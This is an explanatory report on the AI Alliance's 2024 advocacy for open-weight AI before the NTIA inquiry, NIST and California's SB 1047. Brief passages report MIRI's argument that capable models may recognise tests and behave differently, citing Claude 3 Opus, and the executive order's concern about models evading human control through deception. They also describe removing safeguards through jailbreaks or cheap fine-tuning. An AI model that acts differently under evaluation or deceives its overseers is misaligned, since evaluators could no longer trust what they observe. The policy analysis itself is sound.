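# The AI Alliance's advocacy for open-weight AI: the NTIA inquiry, California's SB 1047 and after

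## The AI Alliance and the dispute over open weights at the start of 2024

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open-source artificial intelligence. In 2024 it urged the US and California governments not to put legal obstacles in the way of developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers set by training that determine what a model outputs for a given input. It argued for open release to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that was studying whether to restrict the practice. It also asked California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Both outcomes matched what the Alliance had asked for. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024),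 published in July, recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

An AI model uses a long series of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to best serve the objective the developer chose. A company that keeps its weights private lets customers use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which other software can use the model), but doesn't give them the model itself. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them, whether or not the training data and code are public. NTIA described three consequences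 of publishing weights.

People outside the company can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the original training left out. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that they fit on smaller machines, and merging combines several models into one. All of this takes much less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. It is just as easy for people with bad intentions, who can fine-tune away a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy on. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning them through an API, but the company can still screen what users send and mix safety data into the fine-tuning. NTIA judged that these countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights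 are public.

The developer also cannot take the model back or see what people do with it. A platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete a file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on by other means. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution.

Users can also run the model privately, on their own or rented machines. A hospital or a bank can then process confidential records without showing them to the developer, but the developer also cannot notice misuse. In practice, the loss of control is not quite total. NTIA pointed out that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work.

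Developers can also choose arrangements between the extremes, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages so that problems have time to surface. "Open source AI" is a looser term than "open-weight", and computer scientists disagree about how much a developer must publish for a model to qualify, as Fortune (2023) reported when the Alliance launched. In its comment on the federal government's AI Action Plan, the AI Alliance (2025) considered a formal definition premature and used "open" for models whose weights are publicly available under a licence that permits research and commercial use. A model can meet that definition even if its training data is secret.

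### The coalition and its interests

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. Its launch statement listed the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Cerebras, the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI, many universities, the physics laboratory CERN, and the US government bodies NASA and the National Science Foundation. TechTarget noted that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business AWS were not on the list.

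The founders and the press presented the launch as part of a contest within the AI industry. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) reported it as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) described an industry split over openness, which advocates credited with innovation and needed transparency. IBM's research director, Gil (2023), warned in a commentary of "consolidated control of AI" by a few companies with a closed, proprietary vision. The camps were not clearly divided, however. NTIA counted Google and Microsoft among the developers that had published the weights of some models, and noted that such developers do not always publish their most advanced work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed the Alliance as a place to share tools "whether models are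 shared openly or not".

Most of the aims in the launch statement were technical or educational. The members planned to build benchmarks and safety tools, support open models in many languages and in the sciences, improve the software that AI chips depend on, and train people. The policy aim was to inform the public and policymakers about benefits, risks and "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules aimed at particular uses of AI rather than at the technology itself.

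Many members had money at stake. IBM publishes its Granite models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and offers protection against intellectual-property claims to customers who use them on its watsonx platform, according to TechRadar's *Knowledge and community*. The free models thus bring business to a paid service. Meta publishes the Llama models, so a limit on releasing weights would have affected it directly. Hugging Face described itself to the federal inquiry as an open platform for AI systems (Hugging Face, 2024), and such a platform needs developers who are willing to share. AMD, Intel and Cerebras sell chips for running models, and they gain if many firms run their own models instead of renting access from a few large laboratories.

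The commercial stake in open weights doesn't make the Alliance's arguments wrong, but it is a good reason to check its claims about costs and risks against the documents. Developers of closed models have the opposite interest, since a restriction on weights would remove competitors who give their product away. Interests also differ within the Alliance. A university that wants to take a model apart for research, for example, has a reason to favour open weights that is unrelated to sales.

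It is also unclear whom the Alliance speaks for. It added a footnote to its Action Plan comment stating that the content "is not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization", and it included the same sentence in its response to NIST AI 800-1, draft federal guidance on the misuse of AI models. So one cannot read these submissions as the position of NASA, Yale or even Meta. In its request for a veto of SB 1047, however, the Alliance wrote "We, members of the AI Alliance, share these concerns". The only signature was the coalition's own name, so the statement does not show how many members agreed to it.

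On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025), by then a group of more than 180 organisations, announced that it had incorporated as two nonprofits under different sections of the US tax code. One, a 501(c)(3), is a research and education charity. The other, a 501(c)(6), is a trade association, which the Alliance says "promotes our common business interests" and charges its members fees. The trade association's name varies on the Alliance's own pages, but it has signed as the AI Alliance Association, including in a letter it sent New York's legislative leaders ten days before the announcement to oppose a state AI bill (AI Alliance Association, 2025).

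The association is the more openly political of the two. On its membership page, the AI Alliance warns of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models" and tells prospective members that their dues will pay for policy work, including lobbying. Members in the top tier get a seat on the policy steering committee, and those in the next tier get a vote for that committee. Members in the two lower tiers, one of which is for start-ups and small firms, get neither, so the companies that pay most have the most say over policy. This arrangement did not apply in 2024, when the comment to the Commerce Department and the statements on SB 1047 went out under the name of the coalition as a whole.

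### Anthony Annunziata

The person most closely tied to the Alliance is Anthony Annunziata, a physicist with a doctorate from Yale who previously worked on IBM's quantum computing business. His speaker biography, The AI Conference's *Anthony Annunziata*, credits him with leading the creation of the Alliance together with Meta and with moving IBM's product strategy to open technologies. In September 2024 he was both IBM's Director of AI Open Innovation and co-chair of the Alliance's steering committee. When the Alliance incorporated as a charity and an association, he became founding co-chair of both boards, alongside a Meta representative whom the announcement did not name. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Meta's seat on each board as "to be announced". The August 2026 version listed Annunziata as chairman of the charity's board and a board member of the association.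 It listed nobody from Meta on either board, although Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI scientist, had joined the charity's board.

The arguments in the policy statements belong to the Alliance, which signed them, and not to Annunziata personally. His own recorded views are fewer and shorter, and the clearest are in slides for a conference talk in the month of the veto. In *Open Source AI*, Annunziata (2024) went through five early predictions about the field and answered each in a word or two. He answered "No" to the prediction that "Open source AI is dangerous and closed models are safe." He also rejected the prediction that open models would lag behind proprietary ones in capability.

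The first of these answers is less conclusive than it seems, because the prediction joins two claims and fails if closed models are unsafe, even if open ones are more dangerous. The slide cites mostly surveys of business adoption, along with Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1, about 1,900 IBM customer engagements and feedback from Alliance members. These sources give evidence about whether companies want open models and how well the models perform, but almost none about misuse. Annunziata did not treat safety as solved, and the same slides list evaluation, "especially for safety", among the field's main challenges.

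In October 2024, soon after the veto, Annunziata appeared on the podcast *FLOSS Weekly*, where the discussion covered how hard it is to define "open source" for large models, according to Hackaday. Two months later he was also making a commercial case for open models. TechRadar reported that he hoped models such as Granite would help with the worries about governance, privacy and trust that hold companies back from using AI.

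### Executive Order 14110

The question of open weights reached the federal government shortly before the Alliance existed. On 30 October 2023, five weeks before the launch, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". As NTIA set out the definition, such a model

- is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels);
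- contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training sets;
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such risks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for vulnerabilities; and letting a model evade human control through deception or obfuscation.

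The words "easily modified" matter for open weights because fine-tuning is an easy modification once the weights are public. A model that refuses every dangerous request can still meet the definition, since the order counts models that come with technical safeguards. The size requirement, however, excludes the many capable open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. NTIA acknowledged that parameter counts may not track performance, since better training can let a small model match an older large one.

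Section 4.6 of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and then to report to the president with recommendations. The order did not restrict the publication of weights. NTIA handled the consultation and published its request for comment in February 2024. It received 332 comments, including the Alliance's.

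### Marginal risk

Much of the argument was about marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model's weights adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. NTIA adopted the concept so that open models would not face stricter rules than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks, and it set three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small or weak to meet the definition. Finally, it must come from future releases and add to the risk from models already in circulation, because no rule can recall those.

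An invented example shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose an amateur attempts some harmful task, and a new open-weight model with its safeguards stripped out would give a 6% chance of success. The other figures are equally made up:

| Compared with | Chance of success with that tool | What the new open model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A web search | 1% | 5 percentage points |
| A closed model | 4% | 2 percentage points |
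| An older open model, already public | 5% | 1 percentage point |

Over 1,000 attempts, the new model accounts for 50 extra successes by the first comparison, 20 by the second and 10 by the third. All three figures are correct, but NTIA's conditions require the risk to exceed that of every alternative, so the marginal risk is measured against the highest baseline and is one percentage point. If jailbreaking the closed model were so easy that it also gave the amateur a 6% chance, the marginal risk would be zero, even though the amateur would still be six times as likely to succeed as with a web search.

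Under the third condition, small increases in risk can add up over time. Suppose developers release four more open models, each raising the amateur's chance of success by one percentage point. Judged against its predecessor, each release adds very little risk, but after the fourth the amateur succeeds 10% of the time, against 1% with a search engine. NTIA guarded against the crudest version of this reasoning, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the risks of open and closed models both need managing.

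NTIA reported that commenters generally accepted marginal risk as the right framework. They still had to settle the baseline and what real measurements could replace percentages like these. NTIA had little to offer on measurements, because most research on capabilities used models that developers had already released and provided little evidence about the next model.

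## The NTIA inquiry into open-weight models, February to September 2024

NTIA opened its consultation on 21 February 2024 and accepted replies from the public until 27 March (NTIA, 2024). Its questions went well beyond whether to restrict weights. It asked about definitions, such as whether weights count as "widely available" once 10,000 organisations have them or only once a million do, and for a forecast of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. It also asked how the risks of open models compared with those of closed models and other software, which tests could detect them, whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and what part the government and hosting services such as Hugging Face should play.

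In its background discussion, NTIA gave three paragraphs to the benefits of open models, including cheaper entry for small firms and easier outside scrutiny, and one to the risks. The Alliance was writing to an agency that already took much of its case seriously. The Alliance was also only one of the 332 commenters NTIA (2024) counted.

### The Alliance's comment

The best account of what the Alliance asked of NTIA is the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a summary by a nonprofit that had itself written to NTIA in favour of openness. According to this summary, the Alliance recommended that independent, evidence-based research into reliable ways of assessing marginal risk should shape regulation, that developers of open models should have effective risk-management frameworks, and that regulators should weigh the benefits of open models, in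 particular wider access to the technology and economic growth. The Alliance did not ask NTIA to leave open models unregulated. In its later statement on NTIA's report, it recalled that its comment had also stressed scientific discovery. IBM and Meta submitted separate comments, which present the companies' own arguments.

The first recommendation, to base regulation on research, matters most. Hardly anyone objects to that principle, but measurements of marginal risk were scarce in early 2024. A government that waited for such evidence would not regulate in the meantime, whether the true risk was large or small.

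Researchers at Stanford and Princeton made the same request as the Alliance. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) opens by urging NTIA to consider marginal risk.

### The case for deciding before release

Two groups argued that by the time the evidence arrives, it may be too late to act on it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, wanted better forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) also called for the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

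The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, made the fuller argument in *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024). MIRI argued that nobody can undo a release, so a mistake is permanent. Testing beforehand cannot rule out a mistake, because no method reliably establishes everything a model can do. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, through new prompting techniques, fine-tuning or software built around it, so a model that passes every test may turn out to be dangerous months later. MIRI added that more capable models may recognise a test and behave differently during it, and pointed to an early example in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

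MIRI concluded that a developer should publish weights only if it can be "confident that this will not cause significant harm". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the Alliance's approach requires whoever wants a restriction to show that open release adds risk.

The two sides were much closer on the models available at the time. MIRI thought these systems probably posed no catastrophic risk, because they were not capable enough. It also accepted that open weights let many more outside researchers study how models work, and counted this as a reason to make current models more open. For later, more powerful models, it suggested that the government help researchers get limited access to the internals without publishing the weights.

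If no test can rule out dangerous capabilities, no developer of a powerful model can be confident enough to meet MIRI's standard, and the standard becomes a ban. MIRI did describe a test that could provide some confidence, which a model passes if evaluators use every feasible enhancement and still cannot get dangerous help from it. But MIRI warned that undiscovered techniques might still succeed. Somebody has to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable, and MIRI did not propose a figure.

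### Does the baseline creep upwards?

Another objection is that the marginal-risk standard itself can miss risk that builds up over several releases. In the invented example of the amateur, five releases in a row raised the chance of success from 5% to 10%, but none added more than one percentage point, so a regulator could have allowed each one.

The best reply is that the small increases are not lost. They sum exactly to the total:

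(6 − 5) + (7 − 6) + (8 − 7) + (9 − 8) + (10 − 9) = 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points

If a regulator counts the full point of risk that each release adds, and each release's benefits outweigh that point, then the benefits of all five outweigh the five points together. The moving baseline also reflects what a rule can achieve, because blocking the fifth release would keep the amateur's chance at 9% but would not bring it back to 5%. NTIA applied the same subtraction to benefits, counting only what a new open model adds to the open models people already have.

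This reply works only if the regulator counts every point. If the available tests cannot detect a difference smaller than two points, each of the five releases would show no measurable marginal risk, and the total increase of five points would go unrecorded. This is a serious problem because the measurements in 2024 were so crude. The remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor. The same test would then detect the second release's increase over the original 5%.

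NTIA included something close to this remedy in an appendix, as a template for monitoring the risk that AI helps somebody build a weapon. The template is a grid with two axes. One shows who could build the weapon with a model's help, from a person with a specialised doctorate to an average adult. The other shows where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Each cell lists possible responses. If only a specialist with a doctorate could build the weapon, using heavily regulated materials, the government does nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build it with legally unrestricted materials, the government considers restricting either the models or the materials. The cells correspond to levels of danger, so enough small steps will eventually move a case into a different cell. NTIA offered the cells and thresholds only as an illustration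 and left the real ones to subject-matter experts.

### What NTIA found

In its July report, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights for dual-use foundation models "at this time". It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate, and it declined to say whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their benefits overall.

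The evidence varied considerably by type of harm. NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet, though it cited the protein-structure system AlphaFold in a note as a counterpoint. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought that phishing and similar deception might matter most in the near term. The clearest harm was sexual imagery, because people were already using open models to make abusive images of children and of adults who had not consented. But those models had well below 10 billion parameters, so the best-documented damage came from models outside the definition NTIA had to use.

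NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the situation and being ready to respond, and accepting or even promoting openness. It chose the second. It argued that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge the risks, would slow safety research, and could push investment and talent to other countries. It rejected the third policy because that would limit the government's ability to understand the risks or prepare for them.

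The monitoring programme had three stages:

- **Collect evidence.** The government would encourage audits and disclosure, and compel them where appropriate, including for closed models. It would fund research and keep a list of specific risks, with warning indicators and a threshold for each.
- **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and track how far open models were behind closed ones.
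- **Act on it.** If marginal risks came to substantially outweigh marginal benefits, the options would include restricting access to weights, requiring a licence before release, or measures elsewhere, such as controls on dangerous materials.

NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any restriction on weights, which was close to what the Alliance had asked for. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

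NTIA also conceded MIRI's main point, warning that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models. It proposed addressing this by monitoring closed models, because open models will probably match their current capabilities within months or years. It called this interval the "policymaking runway".

The commenters disagreed about how far open models lagged behind closed ones. CAIP put the gap at about a year and a half. MIRI estimated roughly two years, based on the time between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and the comparable Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. Unlearn.AI said six months to a year. Stability AI thought the gap was closing fast, since an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. All of these figures except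 MIRI's appear in a note to the NTIA report.

Even two years is not long for a government to notice a danger, agree that it is real, find the legal authority to act and write a rule. Eight months looks far too short unless most of that work is already done. NTIA suggested that export-control law or a new act of Congress might supply the authority, but did not examine the question in detail. The plan also assumes that closed models stay ahead of open ones. If a developer published the weights of the world's most capable model, the government would have no time to act before they were public.

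The Alliance's influence on the report is hard to identify. In the first 251 notes, NTIA quotes IBM, Meta, Intel, Hugging Face, CAIP and the Alliance for Trust in AI, which is a different organisation, but does not cite the AI Alliance. One note lists seventeen commenters in support of analysing marginal risk, which was the AI Alliance's first recommendation, but the Alliance is not among them. NTIA's staff may still have read and weighed its comment, but so many others supported the idea that its adoption is weak evidence of the Alliance's influence.

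### The Alliance's reading of the report

The AI Alliance welcomed the report as "forward-thinking". Its statement fairly quotes the central recommendation, including the words "at this time", and the next sentence, on collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting. It omits the sentence after that, in which NTIA advised the government to keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights in future. Someone who read only the Alliance's statement would know that the government might "act", but not that this could mean restricting weights. The statement also omits the finding that the evidence was insufficient in both directions, and does not mention compulsory audits.

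The Alliance quoted the report accurately and was not obliged to summarise all of it, but its next use of the report raises a more serious problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, had published NIST AI 800-1, draft guidelines for developers on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. In its response, the Alliance asked NIST to adopt "the marginal risk standard used by NTIA". It objected in particular to a practice telling developers to implement safeguards against misuse, saying it went against NTIA's guidance. As proof, it quoted NTIA's sentence about not imposing unduly stricter restrictions on open models than on comparable systems.

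The Alliance left out the next sentence, in which NTIA warned against justifying an unsafe release by pointing to equally unsafe systems. NTIA had also designed its standard for a narrower purpose, to decide whether open weights needed their own rules. The quoted sentence is therefore not an argument against a safeguard that every developer should adopt, because such a safeguard does not single out open models.

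The Alliance had a stronger argument about practices that only closed developers can follow. By its account, NIST recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after deployment. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this. The Alliance asked NIST to make neutral recommendations that different kinds of developer could meet in different ways, and to say that guarding against theft of the weights matters only for proprietary models. MIRI had also pointed out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but it concluded that they should hold back the weights of dangerous models.

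The Alliance's other main request was that NIST, which had concentrated on a model's original developer, either cover everyone who adapts, deploys or uses the model, or limit the developer's duties to risks that only the developer can manage. It gave the example of a model that writes summaries. Summarising the lunch options at a local restaurant carries a different risk from summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, and the company deploying the model knows which task the model is doing. This argument is persuasive for accidents and poor design, but much less so for deliberate misuse, which was the subject of the guidelines, because a person who downloads a model to cause harm will not follow NIST's advice. NTIA had similarly written that harms the deployer does not want are easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends.

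The AI Alliance also asked NIST to say more about the benefits of AI, to build on existing frameworks, and to call for research where safety protocols did not yet exist instead of assuming that developers could apply them. It accepted that open developers should identify the most significant misuse risks, attack their own models to find weaknesses before release (red-teaming), fine-tune the models accordingly, and give users safety guides. After release, it said, developers should collect reports of harmful outputs and encourage people to report security flaws, for instance by paying for the reports. These measures can improve the next version of a model but cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded and do not want to update.

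NIST went on to issue a second draft, to which CAIP proposed five changes.

### The monitoring programme after January 2025

NTIA could only recommend its monitoring programme. Other agencies would have had to hire the specialists, choose the indicators and set the thresholds. In January 2025, about six months after the report, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, under which the work had begun. The revocation did not withdraw the report or restrict weights. It is unclear whether any agency set up the indicators and thresholds that NTIA described.

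In its July decision, NTIA justified leaving weights unrestricted partly by proposing that the government monitor for danger and prepare to respond. Developers could keep publishing weights without further action by anyone, but the monitoring needed staff, money and political support. Without it, the government has no planned way of finding out when NTIA's judgment, which applied only "at this time", no longer holds.

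## The campaign against California's SB 1047, May to September 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have placed legal duties on developers, whereas NTIA could only give advice. The Senate passed it on 21 May, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), by a vote of 32 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The Alliance published its objections the same month. Lawmakers rewrote much of the bill over the summer, so some objections that were correct in May no longer applied by September.

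### What the bill required

The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

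The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person, and any other harm of comparable gravity.

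The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion worked like a marginal-risk test, except that the release of other covered models did not change the baseline, because "elsewhere" did not include them. A developer could defend itself by pointing to a search engine, but not to an equally dangerous covered model that a competitor had already released.

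A developer's duties came in three stages:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a full shutdown, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test both the model and modified copies of it.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
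3. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $100 million, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation had hurt somebody, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill set no such condition for injunctions, although Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, describes the attorney general as unable to sue at all until a critical harm had happened or was imminent. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute,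 which supported the bill, also pointed out that a court could order a developer to fix an unreasonable risk before any critical harm occurred.

### The Alliance's objections in May

In its May statement, the Alliance called some of the bill's requirements technically infeasible and argued that they would discourage developers from publishing weights. Its central point, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) summarised it, was that the bill would make companies partly responsible for whatever people created with a downloaded model, even though companies have little or no control over a model after it is downloaded. The Alliance also argued that academics and start-ups would lose access to advanced models, contrary to the bill's stated purpose, and that openness makes AI more secure. It cited Meta's Llama 3 as an example of its members'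 work.

The bill's wording at the time gave the Alliance good grounds for its central point. The text of 16 April defined a "derivative model" as any copy of a model, modified or not, and the amendments of 16 May kept that definition. The only exception was a model that somebody had trained entirely independently. A developer had to take reasonable measures to stop people from using derivatives to cause critical harm, and remained responsible no matter how much further training somebody else did. Brookings, which was otherwise critical of the bill's opponents, counted this among the bill's "real problems".

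Full shutdown was the requirement that critics could most plausibly call infeasible. In the May version of the bill, it meant stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person", defined as any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Read literally, this included strangers who had downloaded the weights. The phrase "a person" does not support Brookings's claim that the early versions "unambiguously required developer control of the model". Wiener may well have intended that narrower meaning, since it makes little sense to oblige a company to shut down models on strangers' computers, but the Alliance was still entitled to object to what the text could mean.

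The May text contained another obstacle to open release, probably the most serious one. Until a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", its developer had to maintain protections against unsafe modification and the ability to shut the model down. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer maintain either. So in practice, a developer could publish a covered model only after earning the exemption, which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, even after other people had modified it. The developer of a closed model that failed this test could still sell access to it behind safeguards.

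Llama 3 was an example of what open release had already produced, but SB 1047 would have covered only a much larger successor. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, an estimate it took from an analysis of Llama 3.

The May definition also covered any model trained with enough computation to perform about as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024, regardless of cost. Because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, a start-up might have reached that level a few years later on a modest budget.

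The two sides often addressed different concerns about access. The bill's findings stated that AI should be accessible to "academic researchers and startups", and it proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly for them. Wiener answered the start-ups by saying that the bill applied only to the largest companies. This answered the claim that small firms would have to comply, which Brookings called perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. It didn't answer the fear, described by Bloomberg Law, that a company like Meta would stop publishing its best models and leave the small firms that build on them with nothing. The Alliance raised a similar concern in September, when it warned of less access to advanced models and more reliance on proprietary ones. Whether this would have happened depended on how many future models would be both large enough to be covered and too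 risky to release under the bill, which nobody could know in 2024.

The security argument also has some merit, because outside experts can examine open models. But most of that examination starts only after a model is released, while the bill's main duties applied before release.

### How the bill changed

Wiener promised changes for open-source developers, and the first came in amendments on 5 June. Committee amendments later that month and a last round in August went further. The table shows how the amendments affected the three provisions that mattered most to people who publish weights.

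| Version | Which newly trained models it covered | What full shutdown had to reach | When responsibility for a fine-tuned copy passed to the person who fine-tuned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | All copies held by "a person" | Never |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, but not models obtained under a standard open licence | When the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computing power |
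| Late June | The same | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August, as passed | The same | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost also exceeds $10 million |

The wording of the shutdown requirement took three attempts. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described the June exception as a response to the concern that only closed models could comply. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, complained that the exception was hard to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then replaced it and said the duty applied only to models that developers themselves control, so the open-source community "can rest easy". The committee's text did limit the duty in this way for derivatives, including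 unmodified copies, but it still listed "a covered model" without mentioning control. Brookings thought this could have caused real confusion. The August version added the missing words, so the objection to full shutdown no longer had a basis in the text.

The change from a percentage to a fixed number of operations also helped open developers, especially those with the largest models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two thresholds are close, since 25% is 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with ten times as many, the percentage rule would have kept the original developer responsible until someone else had used 2.5 × 10^26 operations to fine-tune it. Under the fixed rule, responsibility could pass to the other developer after about an eighth as many operations.

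Other amendments lowered the legal risk for every developer. The August version required "reasonable care", a standard courts have long applied, instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements about compliance and abolished the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. A nine-member board remained, with one seat for the open-source community. Some amendments made the bill stricter. The June amendments abolished the limited duty exemption, so every covered model would have had to meet the bill's requirements, and the August version brought the first compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

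### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy?

Under the final bill, an unrelated firm that fine-tuned a covered model's published weights took over the duties only if it passed both the $10 million test and the test of 3 × 10^25 operations. Whether it passed both depends on the price of computing. The two thresholds for training a new model, $100 million and 10^26 operations, coincide at a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. The table starts from that price and then lowers it to 30 cents.

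| The firm spends | Price per 10^18 operations | Operations it can buy | Who carries the duties for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.00 | 5 × 10^24 | The original developer |
| $12 million | $1.00 | 1.2 × 10^25 | The original developer |
| $12 million | $0.30 | 4 × 10^25 | The firm |

At $1, the firm would have to spend $30 million before it became responsible. The $10 million test matters only if the price falls below about 33 cents. It then protects small firms, which could otherwise become "developers" under the bill by spending a few million dollars.

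The first row needs a qualification, because the final text defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $5 million was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the June version had counted every copy below the operations threshold as a derivative. Even under the literal reading, the original developer would have had to consider such copies before release, since its protocol had to cover the risks of later modifications.

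The Alliance's central objection therefore remained, in a weaker form. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over what most other people did with its model, and fine-tuning that costs far less than $10 million can change a model a great deal. The Assembly committee's staff raised this problem too. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The staff compared this with a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training data, which is 65 million times as many. Yet the bill made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third as much computing power as the initial training, and the staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible".

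Brookings added that people could strip the safeguards from the best open models then available in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a developer who published a dangerous model had not taken reasonable care. The developer also could not use its licence to pass the liability on to users, because the bill voided such terms.

Supporters had a good answer to part of this. California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) set out in April. Brookings argued that SB 1047 mostly clarified what this duty meant for the largest developers. If so, a company that recklessly published a dangerous model faced liability with or without the bill. The bill added the protocol, the audits, the fines and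 an explicit ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. These burdens are real but much smaller than responsibility for everything anyone does with a model.

### The request for a veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate approved the final text the next day. In its September statement in favour of a veto, the AI Alliance recalled its concerns from May and wrote that "those concerns remain". It cited "undue burdens" on open-source development and warned that the bill would weaken California's competitiveness. It did not mention any amendments or propose changes that would have made the bill acceptable.

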